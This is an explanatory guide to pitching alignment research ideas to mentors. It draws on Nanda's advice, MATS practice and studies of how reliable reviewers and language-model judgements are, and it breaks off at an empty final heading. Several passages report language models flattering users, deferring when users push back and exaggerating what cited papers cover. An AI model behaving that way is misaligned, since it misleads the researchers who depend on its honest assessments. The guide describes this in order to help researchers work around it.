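# Pitching alignment project ideas to experienced researchers before building them

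## What Nanda advises and why a short conversation can save weeks

A pitch is a short description of a planned research project that a researcher gives to someone able to criticise it before the main work starts. It may be a page of text, a call, or ten minutes of a weekly meeting. Its main use is to expose a fatal flaw, one that would make the finished project worthless however well the researcher carried it out, after only a few hours of work. Typical flaws are that published or ongoing research has already answered the question, or that a new method does worse than its baseline, the simple existing method it has to beat.

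Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has written a good deal on how newer researchers should choose and run projects. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of AI models' internals to understand why the models behave as they do. Much of Nanda's experience with other people's ideas comes from MATS, a programme that pairs newer AI safety researchers, called fellows (earlier, scholars), with mentors, more experienced researchers who advise on their projects, usually in regular meetings. In a call for applicants in summer 2025, he said he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers within the programme. According to his MATS profile, he has now worked with about 60 fellows.

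MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 631 researchers have taken part in the program since late 2021. The standard format is twelve weeks of full-time work in Berkeley or London, and many researchers stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus help from a research manager.

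This format includes outside criticism of plans. In the past, the first of a MATS fellow's two milestones has been a project proposal or research plan, and research managers often comment on these plans. One large group of mentors starts with a "Project Pitch Session" run by the AI company Anthropic, in which dozens of researchers from several organisations describe projects they would be excited to work on. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out before they submit their preferences. Mentors do most of the pitching there, whereas a newcomer would bring their own idea to a researcher, but in both cases a conversation and a short trial come before a commitment of months.

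### What each text supports

Nanda's advice on pitching is spread across several texts from 2025, which support different parts of it.

*How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), the first post of a sequence, divides research into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, they run quick experiments to find the right question, before they have a firm hypothesis. Understanding begins once they have hypotheses specific enough to write down and test. In distillation, they compress the findings into a few well-supported claims and write them up. Nanda calls ideation crucial, but adds that it can go quickly for someone with a mentor to rely on. He wrote the post for people in interpretability and only hopes that it applies to other empirical sciences with short feedback loops, so it may not apply as well to, say, a governance project.

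The most direct advice on having ideas judged is in Nanda's guide to becoming an interpretability researcher, last updated in September 2025. The advice is for people who have already spent some weeks on mini-projects, which are throwaway research projects that take one to five days and are done mainly to learn. Nanda advises them to write a long list of ideas, ideally have a mentor or at least collaborators rate them, and check how the plans for the few best ideas compare with the most relevant prior work. Elsewhere in the guide, he says bluntly that accidentally repeating finished work is a common mistake in the field, and that there is little excuse for it now that researchers can use language models to search the literature.

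Nanda (2025) makes the argument about wasted time in *My Research Process*, the sequence's second post, which covers mindsets. He counts weeks or months spent on a failed direction among the largest possible time sinks, and asks how a researcher could find out as fast as possible if a direction is doomed. His answer is to look for the assumptions that make the problem interesting, or the confident predictions a hypothesis makes, and test them with the quickest and dirtiest experiments available. A pitch can also expose a doomed direction quickly, often with less effort than even a dirty experiment, so the reasoning extends naturally to pitching. That extension is an inference, however, because the passage doesn't mention mentors.

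The same post's advice on plans is closer to pitching. Nanda suggests writing a plan with a time estimate for each step, and would typically spend no more than a few hours on it. He makes an exception for people whose mentor gives good feedback, because a written plan is a great way to get the mentor's advice.

At the end of the third post, on research taste, Nanda announced a fourth on ideation and choosing a problem, and linked a draft of the whole sequence. But in February 2026, the index of *How I Think About My Research Process* listed advice on writing machine-learning papers fourth and had no entry on ideation. The case for pitching therefore has to rest on the guide, the posts on mindsets and taste, and the call for MATS applicants. Together they support asking experienced people about ideas early, checking prior work before starting, and finding out quickly if an idea will fail.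 They don't estimate how many weeks a pitch saves or require a mentor's approval before starting.

### Slow to learn, quick to use

Research taste is the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions, such as which problem to choose. In the post on taste, Nanda compares it to a neural network in training, which starts out poor and improves with data. Some of that data arrives slowly. A researcher may learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months to learn whether the project idea was good. In the guide, he sorts research skills by the length of their feedback loops: minutes to hours for running and debugging experiments, weeks for recognising a bad idea without first doing a project on it, and months for coming up with good ideas.

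If each project takes four months, a newcomer working alone finds out only about three times a year whether they chose a good problem. At that rate, they would need about ten years to match the thirty-odd papers that Nanda had supervised in MATS by 2025. Nanda suggests treating a mentor's answers as labelled training data, which a newcomer can collect far faster than the results of whole projects.

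That argument is about learning. Nanda makes one that matters more for pitching in the call for applicants, where he explains what a supervisor is for. He says the skills that make up research taste take a long time to learn because the feedback on them is poor, but they "take very little time to use". He describes his main role as lending fellows his taste while they develop their own, by helping them choose a problem, telling them when to leave a dead end, and pointing them to papers they have missed.

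According to the call for Nanda's own stream, each pair of fellows in the early 2026 research phase would get an hour and a half of his time a week for twelve weeks, or 18 hours. Two fellows working the 40 hours a week that MATS normally requires would put in 960 hours in that time, so the scheduled meetings come to about 2% of the hours spent on the paper. Nanda writes in the guide that when he began supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made.

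An experienced researcher can quickly spot a fault that the person with the idea has missed. In one example from the guide, a newcomer plans to change a model's behaviour with a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations while it runs, and would count the project as a success if the behaviour changed. An experienced listener will ask whether the vector works better than rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, because nobody will use the vector otherwise. Asking takes a few seconds, and if the answer is likely to be no, the project needs a different purpose.

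The other example is a kind of work the field has moved past. For some years researchers published papers that identified a circuit, the small part of a model responsible for a given task. Nanda now thinks that identifying a circuit is no longer enough for a contribution unless it reveals something deeper about the model. People catching up on the literature often don't realise this, he writes, and start on lines of research that looked active in the papers they read. Someone who has followed the field over those years can correct that impression in a sentence, whereas reading more of the same papers will not.

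Newcomers cannot easily make up for this by relying on their own confidence, which is weak evidence that an idea is good. Nanda counts conviction as a component of taste that helps researchers get through setbacks, but he warns that people generally acquire it well before their intuitions are right.

Without an outside reader, a fault in the choice of problem can go unnoticed through exploration and understanding and emerge only in distillation, when researchers have already spent nearly all of the project's hours. Nanda notes in the guide that writing up is often when researchers first really understand what their project was about and spot key limitations or experiments they forgot. It is also when they have to compare their work with everybody else's. A pitch makes the researcher do a small part of that writing at the start.

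Some faults can't be found through conversation. Nanda mentions a technique for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, whose inventors attributed its success to a meaningful direction in the model's activations. Follow-up work found that a random vector worked just as well, provided it was large enough to break the model. A listener could have suggested testing a random vector, but only running the test could show whether the direction mattered.

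### The arithmetic, with illustrative numbers

Whether a pitch is worth making depends on a few quantities, which a simple model can combine. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

- *W* is the number of hours the project costs.
- *p* is the chance that it has a fatal flaw.
- *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the flaw if there is one.
- *c* is the cost of the pitch in hours, preparation included.
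- *f* is the chance that a sound project gets a wrong rejection and the researcher drops it.
- *V* is the value of a sound project, expressed in hours of the researcher's ordinary work.

A researcher who skips the pitch loses *W* hours if the project has a fatal flaw and comes out ahead by *V* − *W* if it is sound. A researcher who pitches and obeys the verdict pays *c* in every case. In return they save *W* whenever the reviewer catches a real flaw, which happens with probability *p·d*. They also forgo *V* − *W* whenever the reviewer talks them out of a sound project, with probability (1 − *p*)·*f*. The expected gain from pitching is the difference:

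gain = *p·d·W* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·(*V* − *W*) − *c*

Suppose a project would take four working weeks (*W* = 160 hours) and has a 40% chance of a fatal flaw, and the reviewer catches half of such flaws (*d* = 0.5). The pitch takes four hours, in line with the few hours Nanda would give to a plan. If the reviewer never rejects a sound project, the expected gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 160 − 4 = 28 hours, or most of a working week. The pitch would still break even if *d* were about 0.06, meaning the reviewer caught only one fatal flaw in sixteen.

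Wrong rejections quickly reduce the gain from consulting a reviewer. If a sound project is worth 400 hours and the reviewer wrongly rejects one sound project in ten, the gain falls to 13.6 hours. It reaches zero when *f*, the share of sound projects wrongly rejected, is about 0.19. The gain shrinks this fast because wrongly abandoning a project forfeits 240 hours of net value, while catching a flaw saves 160. The more valuable the sound projects, the more the reliability of the reviewer's "no" matters. How reliable such verdicts are in practice is an empirical question and can't be determined from the formula.

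The model's most damaging assumption is that the researcher drops a project whenever the reviewer objects. A researcher who checks the objection first, and drops the project only if it holds up, raises *c* slightly and lowers *f*. The model also leaves out the chance that the reviewer can fix a flawed project. If the reviewer can turn a quarter of the flawed projects they catch into sound ones that take the same time, the expected gain rises by another 12 hours (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 240).

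The gain from a conversation is smaller once learning is counted. In the post on mindsets, Nanda tells beginners that the learning value of what they do outweighs everything else, so hours on a doomed project are not a pure loss to them. If such an hour is worth half an ordinary one, the first example's gain drops from 28 hours to 12. The formula also omits the reviewer's time, which a busy mentor may reasonably value more highly than the newcomer's.

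Project length matters most for everyday decisions. For a three-day project, with *W* = 24 and the other figures as in the first example, a four-hour pitch gains 0.8 hours. For projects under 20 hours, it takes more time than it saves, even if the reviewer never rejects a sound idea. If a two-line message takes half an hour to write and catches flaws just as often, it gains 4.3 hours on the same three-day project.

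## How to prepare a pitch, choose whom to ask and use the answer

Preparation starts with a long list of ideas, because a reviewer who sees only one has nothing to compare it with. In his guide, Nanda suggests setting aside at least an hour to write down at least 20 ideas, aiming for quantity over quality. This is easier for someone who keeps a file of oddities from earlier projects and questions from reading papers.

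The next step is to rate the ideas. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah recommends asking a respected mentor to rate each idea from 1 to 10, then discussing the ones where the two still disagree after some reflection. Nanda, who credits Olah as an inspiration, adds that researchers should privately rate every idea before looking at the mentor's ratings, because after seeing a 3 it's hard to remember that they would have given an 8. Researchers without a mentor can sort the list by gut feeling, which Nanda thinks is as good a way as any to prune it.

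Having a language model rate the ideas instead may not be an improvement. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six frontier models propose and rank small experiments based on seven recent papers, then had other AI agents attempt all of them. A model's top-ranked experiment was more likely than a random pick to be the one that AI auditors valued most. But Kanke found no evidence that choosing it worked better than taking whichever experiment the model had written down first.

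For the few best ideas, Nanda suggests answering these questions:

- What would success look like?
- Would it surprise me if a month of work turned up nothing interesting?
- What skills does it need, and do I have them or could I easily gain them?
- What models, data and computing power does it need?
- How does it compare with the most relevant prior work?

Suppose a newcomer's favourite idea, which they privately rate 8, is to spend six weeks building a steering vector that makes a model flatter its users less. They define success as "less flattery". They would be very surprised to get no results in a month, since adding a vector to a model's activations nearly always changes something. The skills and a rented GPU are within reach. The idea does well on the first four questions, but only because the newcomer has read "nothing interesting" as "no effect at all". Rachel Prudden suggested to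 Olah a check that is harder to pass through such a misreading. You imagine that another group has published the paper and ask whether you'd be excited to read it. The newcomer has no answer yet to the question about prior work.

### Searching for prior work with a language model

In September 2025, Nanda recommended using models with web search to find relevant papers. He also recommended asking several models the same question, since a point that appears in two answers is probably not made up. He warned that his advice on tools would go out of date fast. Studies from 2026 suggest that the wording of the question matters a lot.

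*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers that had appeared after the models' training. Zyskind kept those papers out of the search results and asked six frontier models whether anyone had already studied each question. Their ordinary answers tended to make open questions sound largely answered. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions unstudied when asked separately for a yes or no on the same evidence, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly. Using a better model won't fix this, because across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

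The models also exaggerated what the papers they cited had covered. Of their 43 claims that a paper answered one of these questions or differed from it in only one core part, 34 were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

It's therefore better to split the request up. The first step is to ask in a fresh chat whether anyone has studied the question, and to insist on a yes or no, a probability and, for a yes, the paper that answers it. The second is to give the model the full text of each cited paper in a separate chat and ask which parts of the question the paper covers (the task or setting, the method, the outcome and the study design). In Zyskind's tests with shared paper lists, asking for the verdict at the top of an ordinary answer raised the share of plain answers from 52% to 63%, while building the answer from the separate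 judgements and paper checks raised it to 92%.

The word "novel" is best avoided. When Zyskind asked models to grade novelty from 1 to 5, they graded a studied question as less novel than an open one only 52% of the time, which is about chance. When models instead estimated the probability that a question had already been studied, they got the order right 84% of the time. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) found that novelty verdicts also depend heavily on the prompt. Telling a model that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Supplying related abstracts or allowing more reasoning helped little.

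Older models judged ideas too generously. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tested seven, including GPT-5 and o3, and none correctly identified any idea as "not novel". But only 15 of the 277 test ideas belonged in that category, and Zyskind has since found that newer models recognise many of the papers behind the ideas, so the benchmark may not test them well. Because models err in both directions, a researcher should care more about the papers a model finds than about its opinion of the idea.

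The reliability of a "no, nobody has studied this" also depends on the search behind it. Zyskind gave GPT-6 Astra 40 questions that researchers had studied, but withheld the paper that answered each one. The model didn't recall the paper from training for 14 of the questions, and it identified only about three of those 14 as studied.

The newcomer has a different problem, which is that their question is too narrow. They ask whether anyone has used a steering vector to reduce flattery in one particular open model released that autumn. The answer is no, with a 10% chance that someone has. That is correct but almost useless, because hardly anyone has studied anything in a model that new. The newcomer should also have asked about steering vectors and flattery in any model.

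### Asking the model for criticism

The same model can then criticise the plan, provided the request doesn't invite praise. Kanke cites a 2026 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that language models were strongly biased towards approving research proposals. Nanda suggests pretending that somebody else wrote the plan, such as a friend who wants brutal honesty and will be offended by anything softer, so that criticism pleases the user.

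Some evidence supports the disguise. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that models defer more to opinions stated in the first person than in the third. (Sycophancy here means flattery and undue agreement.) In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models judged the same content less harshly when users presented it as their own. That experiment used personal disclosures, so it supports the advice about research plans only by analogy.

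Arguing with the model is a bad idea because models often defer to a user who challenges them in a follow-up message, according to *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025). A researcher who thinks an objection is wrong can instead open a new chat and present the objection and their reply side by side, without saying who wrote which.

Because the disguise implies that the user wants a harsh review, the model will write harsh criticism of a good plan too. Nanda thinks a similar prompt for attacking one's own arguments probably won't work but might help. It makes sense to collect specific objections that the researcher can check and ignore the overall tone.

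### The page the reviewer will read

After the search, the researcher should write a page that someone can read in a few minutes. It should state the question, the reason to care about the answer, the first experiment, the baseline, the closest paper and the result that would lead the researcher to drop the project.

Newcomers are probably most tempted to leave out the last of these. Kanke made the models commit to something similar by requiring every proposal to name a hypothesis, its closest prior work and a threshold that a stated statistic had to pass. In one case, four proposals tested the same hypothesis, and all three AI reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three proposals had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. A researcher should therefore choose a threshold that would determine whether they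 continue, and be able to explain the choice.

The newcomer's first attempt has almost none of this:

> I plan to spend the next six weeks on a steering vector for flattery. Flattery is a serious problem in language models and steering is a promising technique, so I think this could have a lot of impact. I'd start by collecting flattering and honest answers, then compute the vector at different layers. Success would be a clear drop in flattery. Does this sound interesting?

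A reviewer can answer the closing question with a polite yes and be no help at all.

### One idea, ten ideas or a proposal

Toby Shevlane, who wrote advice for early-career researchers towards the end of a PhD in AI governance, suggests writing out at least ten ideas and asking someone more senior to rank the best few. Ranking makes the reviewer choose between ideas without having to be rude. Someone who pushes a single idea may get only minor, polite interest, which is much weaker feedback. Shevlane also advises watching for real interest and shifting the project towards the exact question that prompted it.

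But a ranked list gives the reviewer only a line or two per idea, which is too little to spot a missing baseline. Olah quotes Preetum Nakkiran's suggestion of a much longer pitch. Before committing more than a month to something, Nakkiran writes a few pages on why the question is interesting, why the answer will be valuable and what he expects to find, with initial evidence, and then gets feedback.

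These methods work best in sequence. The list is for choosing an idea, the page is for finding its flaws, and the longer proposal makes sense once there is some evidence to put in it. A six-week project needs all three, but a short message is enough for a project of a few days.

MATS requires its fellows to write a research plan. In winter 2023–24, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, every fellow submitted one halfway through the research phase. The plan had to name the AI risk that motivated the work, explain how the research would reduce it and set out a concrete project. Ten former fellows graded the plans, and many of the writers reused parts in grant applications. According to MATS's page for its ten-week autumn 2026 programme, fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through.

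Week five is late for a pitch, and fellows settle more of their project choice in early conversations with mentors. In some streams, mentors offer a short list of projects and discuss which would suit the fellow. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows a lot of freedom to choose, subject to the mentor's agreement, and lets them try several projects in the first week. Fellows in the Anthropic stream can also pitch their own projects. MATS says some streams may ask applicants for a longer research proposal for the programme that begins in January 2027.

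The grades on these plans have not predicted much. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, part of the wider analysis *MATS fellow selection* (2026), compares them with mentors' evaluations in three cohorts. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, fell from 0.23 to 0.11 and then 0.06. The correlation with later publications was close to zero in all three cohorts. The analysis still recommends keeping the plans as a "forcing function", which fits the view that much of the benefit comes from having to write one.

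### Whom to ask, and how

The most famous person in the field is usually a poor choice. Nanda answers any email asking for mentorship by telling the sender to apply to his MATS stream. He recommends writing to a paper's first author, who normally did most of the work, rather than the prominent last author, who is usually the senior supervisor. People who recently joined a research team or published a good paper through MATS often know enough to help and have time to reply.

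The request should be small. Supervising a stranger's project is a big commitment, but a chat about the researcher's paper or some feedback on project ideas is not, and may grow into mentorship later. Nanda suggests opening with who you are and the most impressive thing you have done, then showing that you've engaged with the recipient's work, ideally by linking to something you built on it. The email should be short, with a link to the longer document and a concrete question near the top. Nanda either answers an email at once or never looks at it again, so a question that takes a minute to answer is much more likely to get a reply.

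Peers are easier to find than mentors, and they sometimes know about unpublished work that a search can't find. One MATS fellow from early 2026 avoided two dead ends after learning in casual conversation over dinner that other people were already pursuing the ideas.

### Using the answer

Before sending the page, the researcher should write down what they expect to hear. Nanda recommends doing this before every meeting with a mentor, by listing the questions and predicting the answers, then comparing the predictions with what the mentor says. When a prediction or rating is far off, he advises discussing it until the reason is clear, and asking where any unexpected suggestion came from.

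The newcomer sends the weak pitch to a former MATS fellow they met at a local AI safety group. The newcomer expects a score of 7 and some concerns about which layer of the model to use. The reviewer gives it a 4 and doesn't mention layers. Instead, the reviewer remembers two papers that already used steering vectors against flattery, and asks whether the vector would work better than changing the system prompt.

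The newcomer should check the papers, since people citing from memory can misremember what a study tested. Finding and reading both takes an hour. The first built a vector against flattery in an older model, but compared it only with the unmodified model. The second is about a different behaviour. So prior work has answered part of the question, but the comparison with a prompt is still open.

Nanda also advises paraphrasing what a mentor says and asking for corrections. The newcomer writes back that, as they understand it, nobody would use the vector if one sentence in the system prompt worked as well. The reviewer agrees, but adds that a prompt demanding candour may make a model find fault with good work too, and a vector that avoided this would be interesting. The newcomer would not have learned this if they had accepted the 4 without replying.

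The researcher can also ask what evidence would change the reviewer's mind, a question that is not on Nanda's list. The answer often suggests an experiment. Here, the reviewer would want to see the vector clearly beat a well-tuned prompt, which takes only two days to check. If no result would change the reviewer's mind, the objection is probably about whether the topic matters, and the researcher needs a second opinion more than a test.

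The newcomer rewrites the page:

> Can a steering vector make an open model less flattering about users' work than the best system prompt can, without making it harsher about good work? People ask chatbots to judge their essays and code, and a prompt that demands candour may just make the model negative about everything. The closest paper, which I've read in full, built a similar vector for an older model but compared it only with the unmodified model. My first experiment would take two days and use 200 short drafts with a planted error and 50 sound ones. I'll tune both methods on 50 of the flawed drafts, then count how often the model misses or glosses over the error in the other 150. The baseline will be the best of ten system prompts, with as much tuning time as the vector gets. I'll stop if the vector doesn't beat the best prompt by at least 10 percentage points, or if it makes the model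 invent more faults in the sound drafts. Has anyone already made this comparison?

The ten points come from a rough calculation. If each method fails on about 30% of the 150 drafts, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 150), or about 5 points, so a gap much below 10 could easily be chance. Using the same drafts for both methods should reduce the uncertainty somewhat. Equal tuning time matters because, as Nanda warns, researchers easily put more effort into their own method than into its baseline. The newcomer could also borrow existing tests, such as the scores in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) for how positive models are when they critique arguments, poems and answers to mathematics problems.

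The newcomer can email this version to the first author of the closest paper, with the question about prior comparisons in the first lines, and start a two-day test without waiting for a reply. If the vector passes, its results become the initial evidence for a proposal of the kind Nakkiran describes, covering the remaining weeks. If the prompt does just as well, the newcomer can try the next-highest-rated idea on the list.

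## How far to trust the verdict, and when to experiment first

The reviewer's objections to the steering vector were specific enough to check within days. The score of 4 was a forecast of how the whole project would turn out, and experts seem surprisingly bad at such forecasts.

### How well experts forecast

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, all of which expert reviewers had already scored. Human researchers had written 19 of them and an AI agent the other 24. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a four-page paper. The researchers could change experimental details but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results.

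After the ideas were tried, the average overall score of the AI's ideas fell from 5.4 to 3.4 out of 10, and that of the human ideas from 4.6 to 4.0, so reviewers' initial preference for the AI's ideas disappeared. The correlation between an idea's scores before and after matters more to a researcher choosing from a list. It was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI's, so the first score was nearly useless for predicting the second. These estimates are rough. With only 19 human ideas, the data fit a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, and some of the mismatch must come from different people scoring the ideas each time. But the result agrees with the grades on MATS research plans, which barely correlated with later publications.

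The reviewers' comments help explain the mismatch. When reviewers saw only the proposal, they tended to assume that the method would work. One admitted that the outcome was hard to predict, but judged that the paper would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers at this stage almost never mentioned missing baselines, high computing costs or poor generalisation, but reviewers of the finished papers raised all three. One idea owed much of its appeal to a planned study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper objected to that change.

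This is worrying for anyone who relies on a pitch to catch a missing baseline. Those reviewers were filling in forms, and a mentor who can question the researcher may well do better. Still, it's safer to ask what the method has to beat and how likely it is to do so than to ask "Would this be exciting?", which can lead the reviewer to assume success.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower judgment, which of two published methods had done better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs of methods at about nine minutes a pair. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The best expert on each topic was right 60% of the time overall, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their scores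 on the same pairs, and the best of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would average about 69%.

A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Frontier models of the time that lacked such training did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that similarly trained small models match or beat frontier models. However, the paper covers only language-processing leaderboards and does not establish whether the forecasts help anyone choose a project.

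The experiment used only 45 pairs, so the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. The pairs were also hard to judge, because both methods had made it into a paper, and choosing between two respectable methods is different from spotting one that will fail. The experiment is therefore better evidence against trusting a mentor's choice between two decent ideas than against trusting a warning that an idea will fail.

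Reviewers may also turn down sound ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with a US medical school to randomise who read which proposals in a grant competition. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 of the 150 proposals without seeing the authors' names. They gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Highly novel proposals also lost a comparable amount, although a little novelty raised scores.

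Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. The specialists' ranking still seemed more meaningful than the average of a larger, less expert group, particularly among the best proposals. A newcomer should therefore expect a specialist to sound harsher than an outsider, and compare ideas within one reviewer's ratings rather than across reviewers. Nobody in the experiment could observe how good the proposals really were, so perhaps very novel projects do turn out worse on average and deserved their lower scores.

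Wrong rejections matter because people act on them. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier work that found scientists drop between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. Under the illustrative figures used earlier to calculate the expected gain, if a reviewer rejected half of all projects regardless of merit, a researcher who always obeyed would lose 44 hours per pitch.

The main reason to pitch an idea is to hear specific objections, but none of these experiments measured how often reviewers' specific objections were correct. Even from an expert, "I don't think this will work" deserves much less weight than an objection the researcher can check, such as "Somebody did this in 2024."

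### The objection that mentors mislead

Some researchers would go further and ignore mentors altogether. Olah collected two such views in *Research Taste Exercises*. Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher, blames most of his research errors on listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and says that most of his best work started as ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov, a computer scientist, tells graduate students not to listen to advisers or established researchers, who he says have their own agendas. He argues that graduate school is the only place where people can fail as often as they need to. He concedes that his argument also applies to his own advice.

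Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's comment but warns of survivorship bias. Few people ask for tips on research taste from someone who ignored good advice and wasted two years. Memory is biased in the same direction. Researchers find out that a mentor was wrong when somebody else makes the rejected idea work, but they have nothing to remember when a mentor steers them away from a bad project. Olah also notes that people differ in scientific maturity. He suspects that many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

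The lower scores for highly novel proposals partly support Szegedy. Gorbunov's argument depends more on circumstances, because it relies on failure being a small setback. That may be true over a five-year PhD, but a MATS fellow with twelve weeks has time for perhaps one failed project.

Nanda writes in the guide that many mentors are not great researchers, and that they may have bad taste or taste that doesn't suit interpretability. In the post on taste, he claims only a decent hit rate for his own intuitive recommendations. In the post on mindsets, he tells researchers to feel free to deviate from a plan a mentor has approved. Mentors usually have good general instincts, but the researcher knows far more about the specific problem and so can make better decisions than even a very senior person.

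That last caveat applies more strongly in the middle of a project than at the start. A newcomer who has spent an afternoon on an idea doesn't know more about it than the mentor. After two weeks of experiments they probably do, and a mentor who hasn't seen the results is relying only on general instincts.

### The verdict depends on whom you ask

Two competent reviewers can agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about whether to do it. Ethan Perez, interviewed as an Anthropic researcher in *How I select alignment research projects*, says he sometimes starts from a problem and looks for a way to make progress on it. At other times he tries something that might work, often for a day or less, then writes up the results and motivation and sends the document to colleagues for comments. He thinks alignment researchers underrate the second approach, and that many junior researchers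 spend a month reading critiques when they could have run an experiment in an hour.

A commenter under the interview called this a recipe for "very mediocre projects" that somebody else would have done anyway. Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He guessed that they disagreed partly about whether alignment research is short of good ideas or of people to carry them out. Quickly getting more people to work on existing agendas makes sense to someone who thinks those agendas are good, but has little value to someone who thinks they are poor.

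If a newcomer sent Perez and the commenter a plan for a quick extension of a popular paper, Perez might well encourage it and the commenter would probably call it pointless, though neither would have found a mistake in the plan. Perez's reply suggests choosing a reviewer by whether you'd be proud to have done their last few projects. Olah similarly suspects that PhD students achieve little by pitching their project to a visiting researcher with different interests, and that they would learn more by asking how the visitor chooses problems.

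Perez warns that his approach of starting from whatever seems to work will probably be less effective for junior researchers, unless a mentor can supply a good direction or check that theirs is well motivated. When he sends out a two-page plan, the most useful comment is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded, which he couldn't learn from a day of experiments.

### Trying things without asking

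Nanda doesn't want beginners to seek approval for everything. In the guide, he recommends spending two to four weeks on mini-projects without worrying much about whether the ideas are good. He says people often worry too much about finding the best project and would do better to pick something, such as an extension of a paper, and see what happens.

He thinks it is often good for a researcher to pursue an idea that seems certain to succeed and watch it fail once or twice, especially while projects last only a few days. In the post on taste, he calls this generally the best way to become calibrated, so that a researcher's confidence matches how often they are right. He often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas and don't engage well with criticism, and says that seeing some of those ideas fail tends to help them a lot. The researcher should write down beforehand why they think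 the idea is good and what they expect to happen, since otherwise it's too easy to explain the failure away.

Garrett, Chu and Johannes, a team of MATS scholars, made the opposite mistake. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, they describe choosing a project three times in three weeks. Their first idea was a general method for defining intuitive concepts, such as roundness, in precise mathematical terms. They hoped to apply it later to concepts like agency, but dropped it after reading a book on probability theory and talking to another researcher. Their second idea was a better version of information theory. They dropped that when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked for a concrete example of how it would help solve alignment and they didn't have a good one. By the end of the third week they had settled on studying how reinforcement learning changes a language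 model's weights, and were still planning the experiments.

Conversations with outsiders were useful here because each removed a weak idea before the team had built anything, but the first two ideas had almost no other test. Garrett and colleagues write that both lacked contact with reality, and that any contact would have come mostly through people's opinions. They also conclude that they couldn't have identified the most important problem without doing some research first.

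Praise misled them too. Their mentor, John Wentworth, had called the first idea "the best he's heard yet". According to a footnote, it was among the first he had seen from that group, and the others were even worse. When a reviewer ranks a list, it's worth asking whether the top idea is good enough to work on.

A reader of their post doubted that the third project could work, because the team wouldn't be able to separate changes in agency from the other changes training makes. After some discussion, the reader suggested finding a simpler problem in which a small network could show the difference between reinforcement learning and other training. The team worried that a network that small wouldn't show much, but agreed to try the easy version first, which was probably more useful than another hour of argument.

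### Whether early sharing narrows the search

Pitching early could also lead everyone to try the same thing, if they all show half-formed ideas to the same few people. Boudreau and Lakhani (2014) tested something similar in a two-week programming contest on TopCoder, using a computational biology problem from Harvard Medical School. About 700 people signed up, according to Joho the Blog's notes on a talk by Lakhani. Boudreau and Lakhani randomly assigned some competitors to see each other's solutions during the contest and others to see them only afterwards.

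According to the Innovation Growth Lab's record of the trial, competitors tried fewer approaches when they could see solutions early. Their performance rose smoothly and eventually clustered near the maximum, while performance under late disclosure was less stable. The Lab concludes that early sharing is likely to be more useful when an effective solution already exists, and that late sharing could work better when none does.

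A rival's working code influences people much more than a mentor's comment on a page of text, so a pitch probably has a smaller effect. But the distinction between improving a known method and exploring is still useful. Someone improving a known method, as in the steering-vector project, loses little by showing the plan to everyone. When exploring a puzzling observation that has no good explanation, a researcher might spend a few days on their own hypotheses before asking others for theirs.

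Narrowing isn't always bad. At DeepMind, Perez was searching large datasets for hard questions to test models on, and the filtering kept getting more complicated. A colleague asked whether he had tried generating the questions with a language model, and sent him some examples right after the meeting. The project changed direction within a week.

### Cheaper trials

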